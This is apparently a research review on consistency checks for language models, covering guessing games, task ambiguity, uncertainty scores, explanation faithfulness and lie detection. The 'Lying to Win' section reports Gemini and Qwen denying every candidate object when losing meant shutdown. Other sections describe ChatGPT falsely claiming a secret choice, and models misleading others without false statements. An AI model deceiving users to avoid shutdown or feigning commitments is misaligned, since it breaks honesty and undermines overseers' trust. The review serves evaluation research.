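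(|C₁| / |C₀|) × (|C₂| / |C₁|) × … × (|C_t| / |C_{t−1}|) = |C_t| / |C₀|

An honest host picks one number at random and keeps it. It gives the same answers whenever its number is among the |C_t| that fit them, which also has probability |C_t| / |C₀|. For example, if two answers leave 186 of the 27,216 numbers, both hosts had a 186 in 27,216 chance of giving those answers. Nobody can therefore use the answers in a game to tell which host gave them. In 300 simulated games per host, the average number of guesses needed was 5.92 for both.

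A host that hasn't chosen a secret number can also cheat and still give consistent answers. If it always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible, the average game takes 8.37 guesses, which is 41% longer.

A tester can detect a forgetful host by forking the conversation, even when its answers within a single conversation don't give it away. The tester copies the conversation while several numbers still fit the answers so far, then asks for the secret number in each copy. An honest host gives the same number every time, while a host that picks a new number each time will usually give different ones.

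### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT Voice, in Turkish. A computer read out the guesses, each of which fit all the previous answers. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number and contradicted itself.

| Game | Numbers still possible after each answer | Number named at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864, 186, 3, 0 | contradicted 8 of 8 answers |
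| 2 | 3,864, 186, 18, 2, 0 | contradicted 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020, 1,082, 220, 30, 0 | contradicted 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864, 810, 167, 20, 2, 1, 0 | contradicted 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272, 159, 20, 5, 2, 0 | none, said it had forgotten |

In game 4, 73685 was the only number consistent with ChatGPT's first six answers. The computer guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. In game 5, ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row.

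A contradiction alone does not prove that the host had no secret number, because an honest host can make scoring mistakes. But occasional mistakes would not explain why the number named at the end conflicted with most of the answers. The researchers note that the early answers looked like those of an honest host. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT was keeping track of the game, since the simulated host that ignored the history also got through two turns without a contradiction in 88% of games.

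By one estimate, ChatGPT took its earlier answers into account on about 30% of turns, but the data fit anything up to about 60%. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five games, on one account and in one language.

### What a cryptographic commitment adds

Private memory lets a host keep a secret, but the user still has to trust that it did. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a method that lets the user check. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but finding a text that produces a given string is practically impossible. The game then runs as follows:

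1. A server outside the model draws a random number and a long random string, called a salt.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and shows it to the user before the first guess.
3. A program scores each guess, and the model only reports the result.
4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt. The user computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

Without the salt, the user could cheat by hashing all 27,216 numbers to see which one matches. The hash would expose a host that changes its number, including the cheating host that stretches games to 8.37 guesses, because a different number would give a different hash. Once the user knows the number, they can also check every score.

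The user needs the full hash for this. In a voice conversation, the researchers suggest reading out the first few characters and showing the rest in the app. Eight characters have only about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so a dishonest server could try new salts until a different number gave the same eight.

Because the server picks and stores the number, this method makes the game fair, but it does not make the model any better at keeping a secret. A hash cannot replace that storage. In the Hangman test, Gemini 3 offered to restart the game and print a hash of its word at the beginning. Even if it had computed the hash correctly, it could not have recovered the word from the hash on the next turn.

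## Does agreement across repeated samples show that a task was clear?

Agreement across repeated samples does not reliably show that a task was clear, because a model with a strong preference can answer an unclear request the same way every time. Disagreement does not reliably show that a task was unclear either, since a model can give different answers to a clear request such as "Name a prime number". Many tools and studies nevertheless infer that a request was clear if all the model's answers match and unclear if they differ.

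ClarifyGPT, a programming tool from 2024, treats agreement across samples as a sign that a request was clear. It has a language model write several programs for one request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks the user a clarifying question only if the programs behave differently. SpecFix, from 2025, uses such differences to repair the wording of the request. Other methods treat matching programs as a sign that the program is correct. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reviews these tools and tests the assumption behind them.

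Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) make the same inference outside programming. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, they use it to defend UPHELD, a benchmark of everyday dialogues by professional script writers. UPHELD compares a model's next turn with the human writer's, which would be unfair if many different replies were equally good. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 turns from the dialogues and two answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. GPT-4o then judged its own pairs and found similar content in 93% of the dialogue pairs and 74% of the question pairs. The researchers conclude that the dialogues leave room for few different replies.

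The 93% agreement may only reflect GPT-4o usually giving the same one of several good replies. If two replies were equally good, a model that gave one of them a little over 96% of the time would also reach 93% agreement. Human ratings in the same paper suggest that the dialogues do allow more than one reasonable reply. Annotators found the replies of different models about equally reasonable, even though some models came much closer than others to the content of the human writer's reply.

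In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each question and had a second model explain why they differed. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes names Robert Borden, who left office that July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who replaced him. The second model can infer from these answers that "in 1920" is ambiguous and that the first model has the relevant facts. Disagreement fell sharply when the researchers clarified the questions that the second model had labelled ambiguous, but clarification made little difference where the second model had diagnosed a gap in knowledge.

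However, the method examines only questions with a lot of disagreement, using an entropy cut-off of 0.89. If the paper measures entropy in bits, ten answers split six to four would pass the cut-off, while ten split seven to three would just miss it. An ambiguous question that received ten identical answers would never reach the second model.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Richter and Papadakis used three collections of Python tasks: MBPP (378 short problems for beginners), HumanEval (164 problems) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems published from January 2025 onward). Each task comes with tests that define the behavior its author intended. For MBPP, they used three sets of rewritten tasks. The ambiguous versions allow several readings, the incomplete ones leave out a requirement, and the contradictory ones have conflicting requirements. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench each had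 one under-specified version.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote up to 25 programs per task at a temperature of 0.8. Two programs P and P′ belong to the same group if they give the same output on every input x in a set of test inputs T, however different their code looks:

P(x) = P′(x) for every x in T

When a task allows several readings but all the samples fall into one group, the result is a semantic collapse. The researchers call the collapse benign if the shared behaviour passes the author's tests and detrimental if it does not.

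One of the original MBPP tasks asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "pear", the answer could be 7.5 (the largest number), 3 (the largest integer) or "pear" (the last string in alphabetical order). Claude returned the largest number every time, but the correct answer in the tests is the largest integer. If none of the test lists contained a decimal, programs that return the largest number and programs that return the largest integer would give the same outputs and be grouped together.

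The paper calls Claude's interpretation incorrect, but the program is a valid answer to the request as written. "Detrimental" collapse therefore includes both mistakes and valid answers that the author did not want, and the paper does not count them separately. This distinction does not apply to contradictory tasks, because no program can satisfy the whole request.

### How often unclear tasks produce one behaviour

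Unclear wording made the samples more varied on average. The researchers measured inconsistency as the chance that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen test input. With unclear wording, inconsistency was 2.79 times as high as on the original tasks, a result the paper illustrates with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The average doesn't show how many tasks had no variation at all. For between 50% and 73% of the under-specified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewriting, all ten samples behaved the same way. A tool like ClarifyGPT would have asked no questions about these tasks. The table breaks down the results for GPT-4.1-mini, calculated from figures in two parts of the paper.

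| Under-specified version | One behaviour in ten samples | Intended behaviour (benign) | Another behaviour (detrimental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57% | 7% | 50% |
| HumanEval | 76% | 65% | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53% | 21% | 32% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the model converged on the intended program slightly more often than on a different one. MBPP is a public benchmark, so the original task may have been in the model's training data, and the model may have reproduced the usual solution from memory. The agreement therefore doesn't necessarily show that the wording was clear enough.

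The HumanEval result is weak evidence about unclear tasks because the rewritten descriptions kept examples of inputs and outputs, which can make a task clear even when the text is ambiguous. On LiveCodeBench, most of the detrimental collapse probably reflects the difficulty of the problems, since it was at least as common with the original wording. MBPP supports the paper's argument most strongly, because detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of its original tasks and 23% to 55% of the under-specified ones.

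Taking more samples reveals more behaviours, but some of the paper's figures for larger samples look odd. The share of tasks with only one observed behaviour should fall more and more slowly, because tasks with likely alternatives tend to show a second behaviour early. For Qwen3 on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share fell from 86% with five samples to 73% with ten, then to 24% with 25. Based on the first two figures, it should have been at least 45% with 25 samples, apart from chance variation, if the samples were independent and each behaviour's probability stayed fixed. Something other than the number of samples probably changed between the runs.

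How much a user should infer from ten matching programs depends on how often clear requests also produce them. Suppose that half of all requests are unclear, and that all ten programs match for 60% of the unclear requests and 85% of the clear ones. A match lowers the probability that a request was unclear only from 50% to 41% (0.60 / 1.45), while a mismatch raises it to 73% (0.40 / 0.55). In this invented case, a user learns little from agreement, but disagreement is a useful warning that the request was unclear.

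In practice, a tool has no access to the task author's tests and must generate its own inputs. Richter and Papadakis tried this on Claude's programs, using 1,000 generated inputs per task. Detrimental collapse became slightly more common on most of the benchmarks, by up to 14% on HumanEval, because the generated inputs missed some differences between programs. On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse fell by about half.

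### Clarifying questions that come too late or not at all

The researchers also simulated a conversation in the style of ClarifyGPT, with GPT-4.1-mini as the programmer and a language model that knew the intended program as the user. It ran as follows:

1. The programmer writes several programs for the request.
2. If they fall into more than one group, it asks a question about the difference.
3. The user answers, the request is updated, and the programmer starts again.
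4. Once all the programs behave alike, the conversation ends with one of them as the solution.

| Task version | Correct without questions | Correct after questions | Correct with original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

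(The identical results of 51.3% for ambiguous and incomplete tasks may be a copying error in the paper.)

Asking the user questions helped, and most of the gain on ambiguous tasks came from the first question, which raised the success rate to 46.8%. But 48.7% of the ambiguous tasks still ended with a wrong program. In 23.0% of ambiguous tasks, all ten programs had the same wrong behaviour at the start, so the user never got a question. The other 25.7% ended with a wrong program after at least one question.

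Those later failures occur because the programmer can ask only about differences between its own programs. If every program for the mixed list returned the largest number, but some crashed on an empty list, the programmer would ask about empty lists. The user's answer would settle that point but leave the real misunderstanding uncorrected.

The paper reports that detrimental collapse rises over the conversation, from 23.0% of ambiguous tasks to 48.7%. This rise is partly due to how collapse is defined, because a conversation ends only when one group of programs remains, and every wrong solution at that point counts as a collapse.

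### What ten identical samples can rule out

Even as a measure of the model's own preferences, ten samples are not very precise. Suppose that all the behaviours other than the observed one have a combined probability of ε. The chance that k independent samples all miss them is (1 − ε)^k. To have 95% confidence that the alternatives would have appeared, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − ε)^k ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

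At 95% confidence, ten identical samples rule out only alternatives with a combined probability of more than about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). For example, if a model writes a program that returns the largest number 80% of the time and one that returns the largest integer 20% of the time, about 11% of ten-sample sets (0.8¹⁰) will contain only the first kind.

The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, along with the researchers' estimates of what it cost in 2026 to run Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks.

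| Identical samples | Alternatives ruled out at 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | above 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | above 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | above 1% | about $391 |

Tools have been using smaller samples. ClarifyGPT's developers used 25 with GPT-3.5, while later studies of more expensive models used ten or five. Raising the temperature is a way to find alternatives without the cost of extra samples. When Richter and Papadakis raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks fell from 15.1% to 10.3%.

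No number of samples can show that a task was clear, because samples measure how the model distributes its answers, and clarity depends on which answers the task's wording permits. A tester who drew a million programs would know the model's probabilities very accurately, but the request for a maximum would still allow three readings.

### Valid variety can look like ignorance

Researchers also use repeated samples to compute uncertainty scores, which are meant to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Some scores measure agreement between samples, others use the probability of the answer, and the simplest are the model's own ratings of its confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 of them on 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second asks for any one of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil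 War." The third leaves out a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?"

A common score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

U = −log p

If a model gives each of N valid answers with probability 1/N, then U = log N. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 for one valid answer, 0.69 for two and 1.39 for four. A model that gives four right answers equally often, and never a wrong one, gets the same score as a model that spreads its responses evenly over four answers to another question when only one is right. Scores based on agreement have the same problem, because two samples from the first model match only 25% of the time.

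Averaged over five models, all 16 scores in the study were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when questions had several right answers. The study rates this ability on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups, scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on questions with several. The scores also became less reliable on newer models. For GPT-5.6, counting the different meanings among the samples scored 0.34 on questions with one right answer and −0.03 on questions with several.

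For two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, some scores worked slightly better when several answers were right. The paper suggests that these models may repeat one valid answer because they don't know the others, which could make them look more certain.

When a question was ambiguous, the models usually picked an interpretation and answered it, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The paper's statement that ambiguity "deflates" uncertainty is based on this comparison and does not mean that the models were more certain than on clear questions they answered correctly. A system that used such a score to decide when to ask for help would miss many of the ambiguous questions.

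The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. But the prompt required them to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which left little room for a question. These low rates are poor evidence of how often the models would ask for clarification in an ordinary chat.

### Why an earlier study was more reassuring

In 2024, agreement between samples had seemed to work well for questions with multiple answers. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) tested models on 2,042 questions with several right answers each, covering general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. On the general-knowledge questions, the models spread their probability over more answers as the number of right answers grew. The probability of the top answer fell, but the combined probability of the five most likely tokens stayed about the same.

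Agreement among five samples still predicted correctness well. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC for agreement averaged 79% on questions with one answer and 78% on questions with several.

The wording of the questions explains much of the difference from the 2026 results. Yang and colleagues asked for all the right answers, so two good responses would list nearly the same ones. *Why Don't You Know?* took some of the same questions but asked for only one answer, so two good responses may have nothing in common. Whether disagreement signals a problem therefore depends on what the question asks for, even when the facts are the same.

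The 2024 study also contains an early hint of semantic collapse. For Llama 3 8B, moving from questions with one right answer to questions with several reduced the AUROC of an entropy score by 11 points on MAQA's general-knowledge questions but by only 2 on AmbigQA, whose questions people had found ambiguous. The researchers explain that a model tends to choose one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer that.

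### Testing the inference directly

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether variation across samples shows that a question is ambiguous. One of their questions, from AmbigQA, is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. The researchers drew ten samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B and counted the different answers.

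The number of answers barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. No other measure based on output probabilities or samples exceeded 0.55. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. It had no such advantage on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, where it scored 0.54 to 0.56 and the number of answers scored 0.56. However, another language model produced the TriviaQA labels, so labeling errors may have hidden a difference.

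The researchers also found that uncertainty scores predict mistakes well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, so they gave their error predictor an estimate of how ambiguous each question was. For Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA, this raised the performance of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76, on the same scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Ambiguity probably does not account for most of this gain. When the predictor received the dataset's own ambiguity labels instead of the estimate, performance rose only to 0.67. For another uncertainty score, the estimate raised performance from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels did not help. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also contain clues about mistakes unrelated to ambiguity, because it draws on several features of the model's output.

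### Looking at the question instead of the answers

If samples are a poor guide, a system can prompt a model to check the question itself. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, prompted the small model Qwen3-4B to classify questions as fully specified or under-specified. The paper's title is one of the questions the model flagged as under-specified. It doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. In samples from four standard question-answering datasets, the share of questions flagged ranged from 16% in TriviaQA to 53% in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions.

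The classifier was right about 71% of the time on one set of labelled questions and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked. If its errors were spread evenly, it would flag about a quarter of the questions in a dataset where every question was clear. The 16% it flagged in TriviaQA could therefore be mostly false alarms, but the 53% it flagged in FRAMES is harder to explain that way.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the flagged questions than on the others, and rewriting the questions usually helped. GPT-4o's score on flagged questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, rose from 37% to 57%. But the model that rewrote the questions could see the expected answers, so it may have added clues as well as missing details. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as an upper bound. They found that the rewritten questions shared few words with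 the answers, which suggests the model wasn't simply copying the answers into the questions.

Classifiers of internal activations, called probes, can also detect missing information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six open models to recognise questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. This is a related but different problem, since a word problem with a missing quantity may have no justified answer. Probes transferred well between datasets with the same kind of missing information, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about a passage.

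The probes did not transfer from single questions to conversations in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time. They often performed at or below chance in the layers where they had worked best, and they typically classified the model as having enough information one or two turns before it did. Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.93. But a classifier given only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91, so the activations may add little information beyond the text.

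Kamiński and colleagues then used these probes to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. A simulated user answered using the list of requirements not yet revealed. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a correct solution under each of four policies.

| Model (2025–26) | Always answers | Asks when the probe detects a gap | Asks whenever information is really missing | Restates the conversation before its final answer |
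|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.4% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6% | 58.4% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

Between 74% and 88% of the probe's questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random. But prompting the model to restate what the user had said worked better than the probe for Qwen and Granite, and about as well or slightly better for the other two models.

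Better detection would have made little difference. The third policy, which used the true labels and so never missed a gap, beat the probe by at most 8 points. The models seem to have had more trouble using the user's replies than recognising that they needed them. Qwen3.5 solved fewer tasks when it asked at exactly the right moments than when it never asked.

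## What can a consistency score show about beliefs, explanations and honesty?

People often use consistency scores to judge things they cannot see directly, such as what a model believes, whether its explanations are true and whether it is lying. These judgements are harder when several answers are valid.

### What an inconsistency proves

Consistency checks are especially useful when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied them to chess evaluations, forecasts and legal decisions. If a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. We can tell this before the first match, because the team cannot win the tournament without getting through the group stage.

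In general, if some questions x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, their true answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is false, but answers that satisfy Q may still all be false. GPT-4 failed many of these checks in 2023. Its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event should have added up to 100%, but in 11% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. On questions that tested Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, 59% of its sets of forecasts were seriously inconsistent.

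The argument works only if each question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it yet. The sequence 7, 11, 15 has no single true continuation, so a model that answers 19 and separately gives the bitwise rule contradicts itself, though neither answer is wrong.

The contradiction doesn't reveal conflicting beliefs either. "19 is a valid next number" and "the bitwise rule is a valid rule" are both true. A person who understood the sequence would believe both, and might still pick 19 when asked for a number and the bitwise rule when asked for a rule. A sincere answer to a factual question, such as which network first showed *Seinfeld*, reveals what the speaker believes, but a sincere answer to an ambiguous question reveals only which acceptable answer the speaker picked. Agreement also shows only which answers were picked, since a model that always gives 19 and 4x + 3 may also represent 15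 as valid.

### Is there a belief to measure?

Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that consistency research rests to some degree on the assumption that models hold beliefs. They cite *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) as a paper that scrutinises this assumption. Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may help it predict text. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question, and they mainly doubt the methods for measuring those beliefs.

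Some probes are meant to detect, from a model's internal values, whether it represents a statement as true. One kind is trained on statements labelled true or false. In a test on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, these probes classified 83% of science statements correctly, but only 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not in other sentences.

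The other kind of probe uses consistency alone, without labels. It looks for an internal signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met this condition almost perfectly, but their accuracy in distinguishing true statements from false ones was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is chance. Most of them had learned to detect which sentence contained a negation.

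Better training data might not solve the problem, because signals for things other than truth can be just as consistent. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

If P(x) means that most people believe x, a signal for "true and widely believed" passes the same check as a signal for "true".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore requires more than coherence. To count as a belief, an internal representation should also be accurate, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann add, following earlier work, that the representation must be capable of being wrong. This is hard to test with ambiguous items. The answer 19 could be wrong as a guess at the rule the puzzle's author had in mind, but it is still a valid continuation.

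A model may also have a good reason to change its answer between prompts. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that everything in a prompt can serve as evidence. For instance, a request for a Python function might suggest a more technical rule than a request for the next number.

### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

A consistency score can't show whether a model used the rule it states. Suppose a model continues 7, 11, 15 with 19 and elsewhere gives the rule 4x + 3. It may have used that rule to get 19, but it may also have just added 4 to 15 or computed (4x) OR 3. All three procedures give 19, so the score would be the same.

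A mismatch doesn't show that the stated rule is a false explanation either. The model may have used 4x + 3 in the first conversation and the bitwise rule in the second, and described the second calculation correctly. The second conversation didn't include the first, so the stated rule wasn't an explanation of the earlier answer. To test explanations, a researcher has to ask for the answer and the reason in the same conversation.

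Even then, a matching explanation may not be faithful, because it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests of faithfulness actually measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways.

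Existing tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful often disagreed when run on the same 11 open models. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, all of GPT-2's explanations counted as faithful under one test and none did under another. The first test adds a misleading hint and treats an unchanged answer as a good sign, while the second cuts the model's reasoning short and treats an unchanged answer as a bad sign. GPT-2 got opposite results because it hardly ever changed its answer.

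Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each token of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. On 7, 11, 15, it might show that the model relied mostly on the 15 for its answer but on all three numbers for its rule. The researchers still call this a measure of self-consistency. Matching patterns would not prove that the rule produced the answer, because two different calculations can rely on the same numbers.

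Other research suggests that models often don't use the rules they state. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that when models inferred answers from examples, most of their correct answers did not depend on finding a correct rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule learning in text games. Models that were better at stating the rules also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker for models (0.54) than for people (0.85), and some models may have succeeded by recalling examples they had seen.

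A model can also propose a rule that works and then fail to apply it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), models proposed rules for a task called MiniSCAN. Accuracy was over 80% when a program applied the rules, but almost zero when the models applied their own rules.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way:

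1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, and predicts what the first model will answer.
3. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

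If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour.

Most of this information did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outside observer does not. But about nine tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply, just as almost any capable model that saw the answer 19 could suggest 4x + 3.

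Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. This explanation fitted the first answer, and the contradiction appeared only when the researchers swapped the men and the women and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

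Of the study's seven datasets, the one on moral dilemmas is closest to an under-specified task, since people can defend either choice. It also had the lowest average gain, 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

Random variation can make truthful explanations score poorly, because a model whose choices vary randomly may explain each one correctly and still be unpredictable. The researchers estimated that, given this variation, the gain could reach at most 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored only about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

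*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and models predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions.

### Denying every candidate under threat

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, used a forking test to look for lies. They asked three models to choose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and play a version of Twenty Questions. At every turn, the model had to answer yes or no and write down its selected object and its reasoning. After a few general questions, the researchers copied the conversation once for each object that still fitted the model's answers, and asked in each copy whether that object was the selected one. They counted a game as deceptive if the model answered no in every copy.

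Each model played 300 games per condition, covering ten lists in every possible order. The table shows the share of games in which it denied every candidate.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The model loses if the user gets a yes | 0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Losing leads to shutdown | 0% | 26.7% | 42.0% |

The threat clearly changed how Gemini and Qwen behaved. A missing choice is also less likely to explain the results here than in the Hangman games without private memory, because the conversation the researchers copied included the selected object.

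The results do not show whether the models lied about that object, because the score uses only the yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model has written "apple" up to the point where the researchers copy the conversation. These are some of the things that could happen next:

| In the copies, the model … | Counts as deceptive? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| keeps writing "apple" but denies every object | Yes | It makes a false statement about a recorded choice |
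| writes a different object from the one in the question each time, and answers no | Yes | It changes its choice, and each answer is true of the new one |
| keeps writing "apple", denies the apple and says yes to the banana | No | It makes a false statement that the score misses |

Changing the object to avoid losing would still break the rules, which tell the model to keep its selection fixed, but it is a different kind of cheating from denying an object the model has just written down. GPT-4o's score of 0% means that it said yes to at least one object in every game. As the third row shows, that object need not have been the one it had written down, so the score does not prove that GPT-4o was honest.

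### Lying or having nothing to report

Some models in the number-guessing and Hangman experiments also denied every candidate, although they faced no threat and had no stored choice. The rule in *Lying to Win* would count these denials as deception. A model with no stored choice may be wrong to claim that it has chosen something, but it cannot be hiding its choice.

To separate the two cases, a tester has to compare each answer with a record of the choice. The outputs from *Lying to Win* should already allow this, because the object and the answer appear side by side. Playing the same games without the written object would show how often a model denies everything only because it has no choice to consult.

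It also helps to know that the model can answer correctly when it has no reason not to. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The games without a threat could provide this comparison for *Lying to Win* if the models' answers in them matched the objects they had written. But nobody told the models to deceive, so their motive would still have to be inferred.

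Lies are harder to identify when there is no written record. Cooney (2026, *Did you lie?*) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held these beliefs. Three detectors used internal values or output probabilities, and they did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the experiment favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

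A consistent model may still be dishonest. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may often be true, but a liar can also stick to one story. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably misled others without saying anything false. Such misleading statements need not contradict each other, so a consistency check could easily miss them.

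### Training a model to agree with itself across languages

Some developers may want to raise a consistency score by training for it. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) does this for questions whose answers depend on culture. In its opening example, a model has information that the user is British but answers a literature question with Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish.

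In the C-3PO method, a model answers the same multiple-choice question in eight languages. If it gives the same answer in at least two languages and no other answer is as common, that answer becomes the target, so nobody has to decide which answer is correct. Training then makes the model more likely to give the target, and less likely to give a different option, in all eight languages.

They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a chance-adjusted score with a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for three open models from 2024.

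| Model | Agreement across languages | Answers that fit the user's stated country | Accuracy on cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

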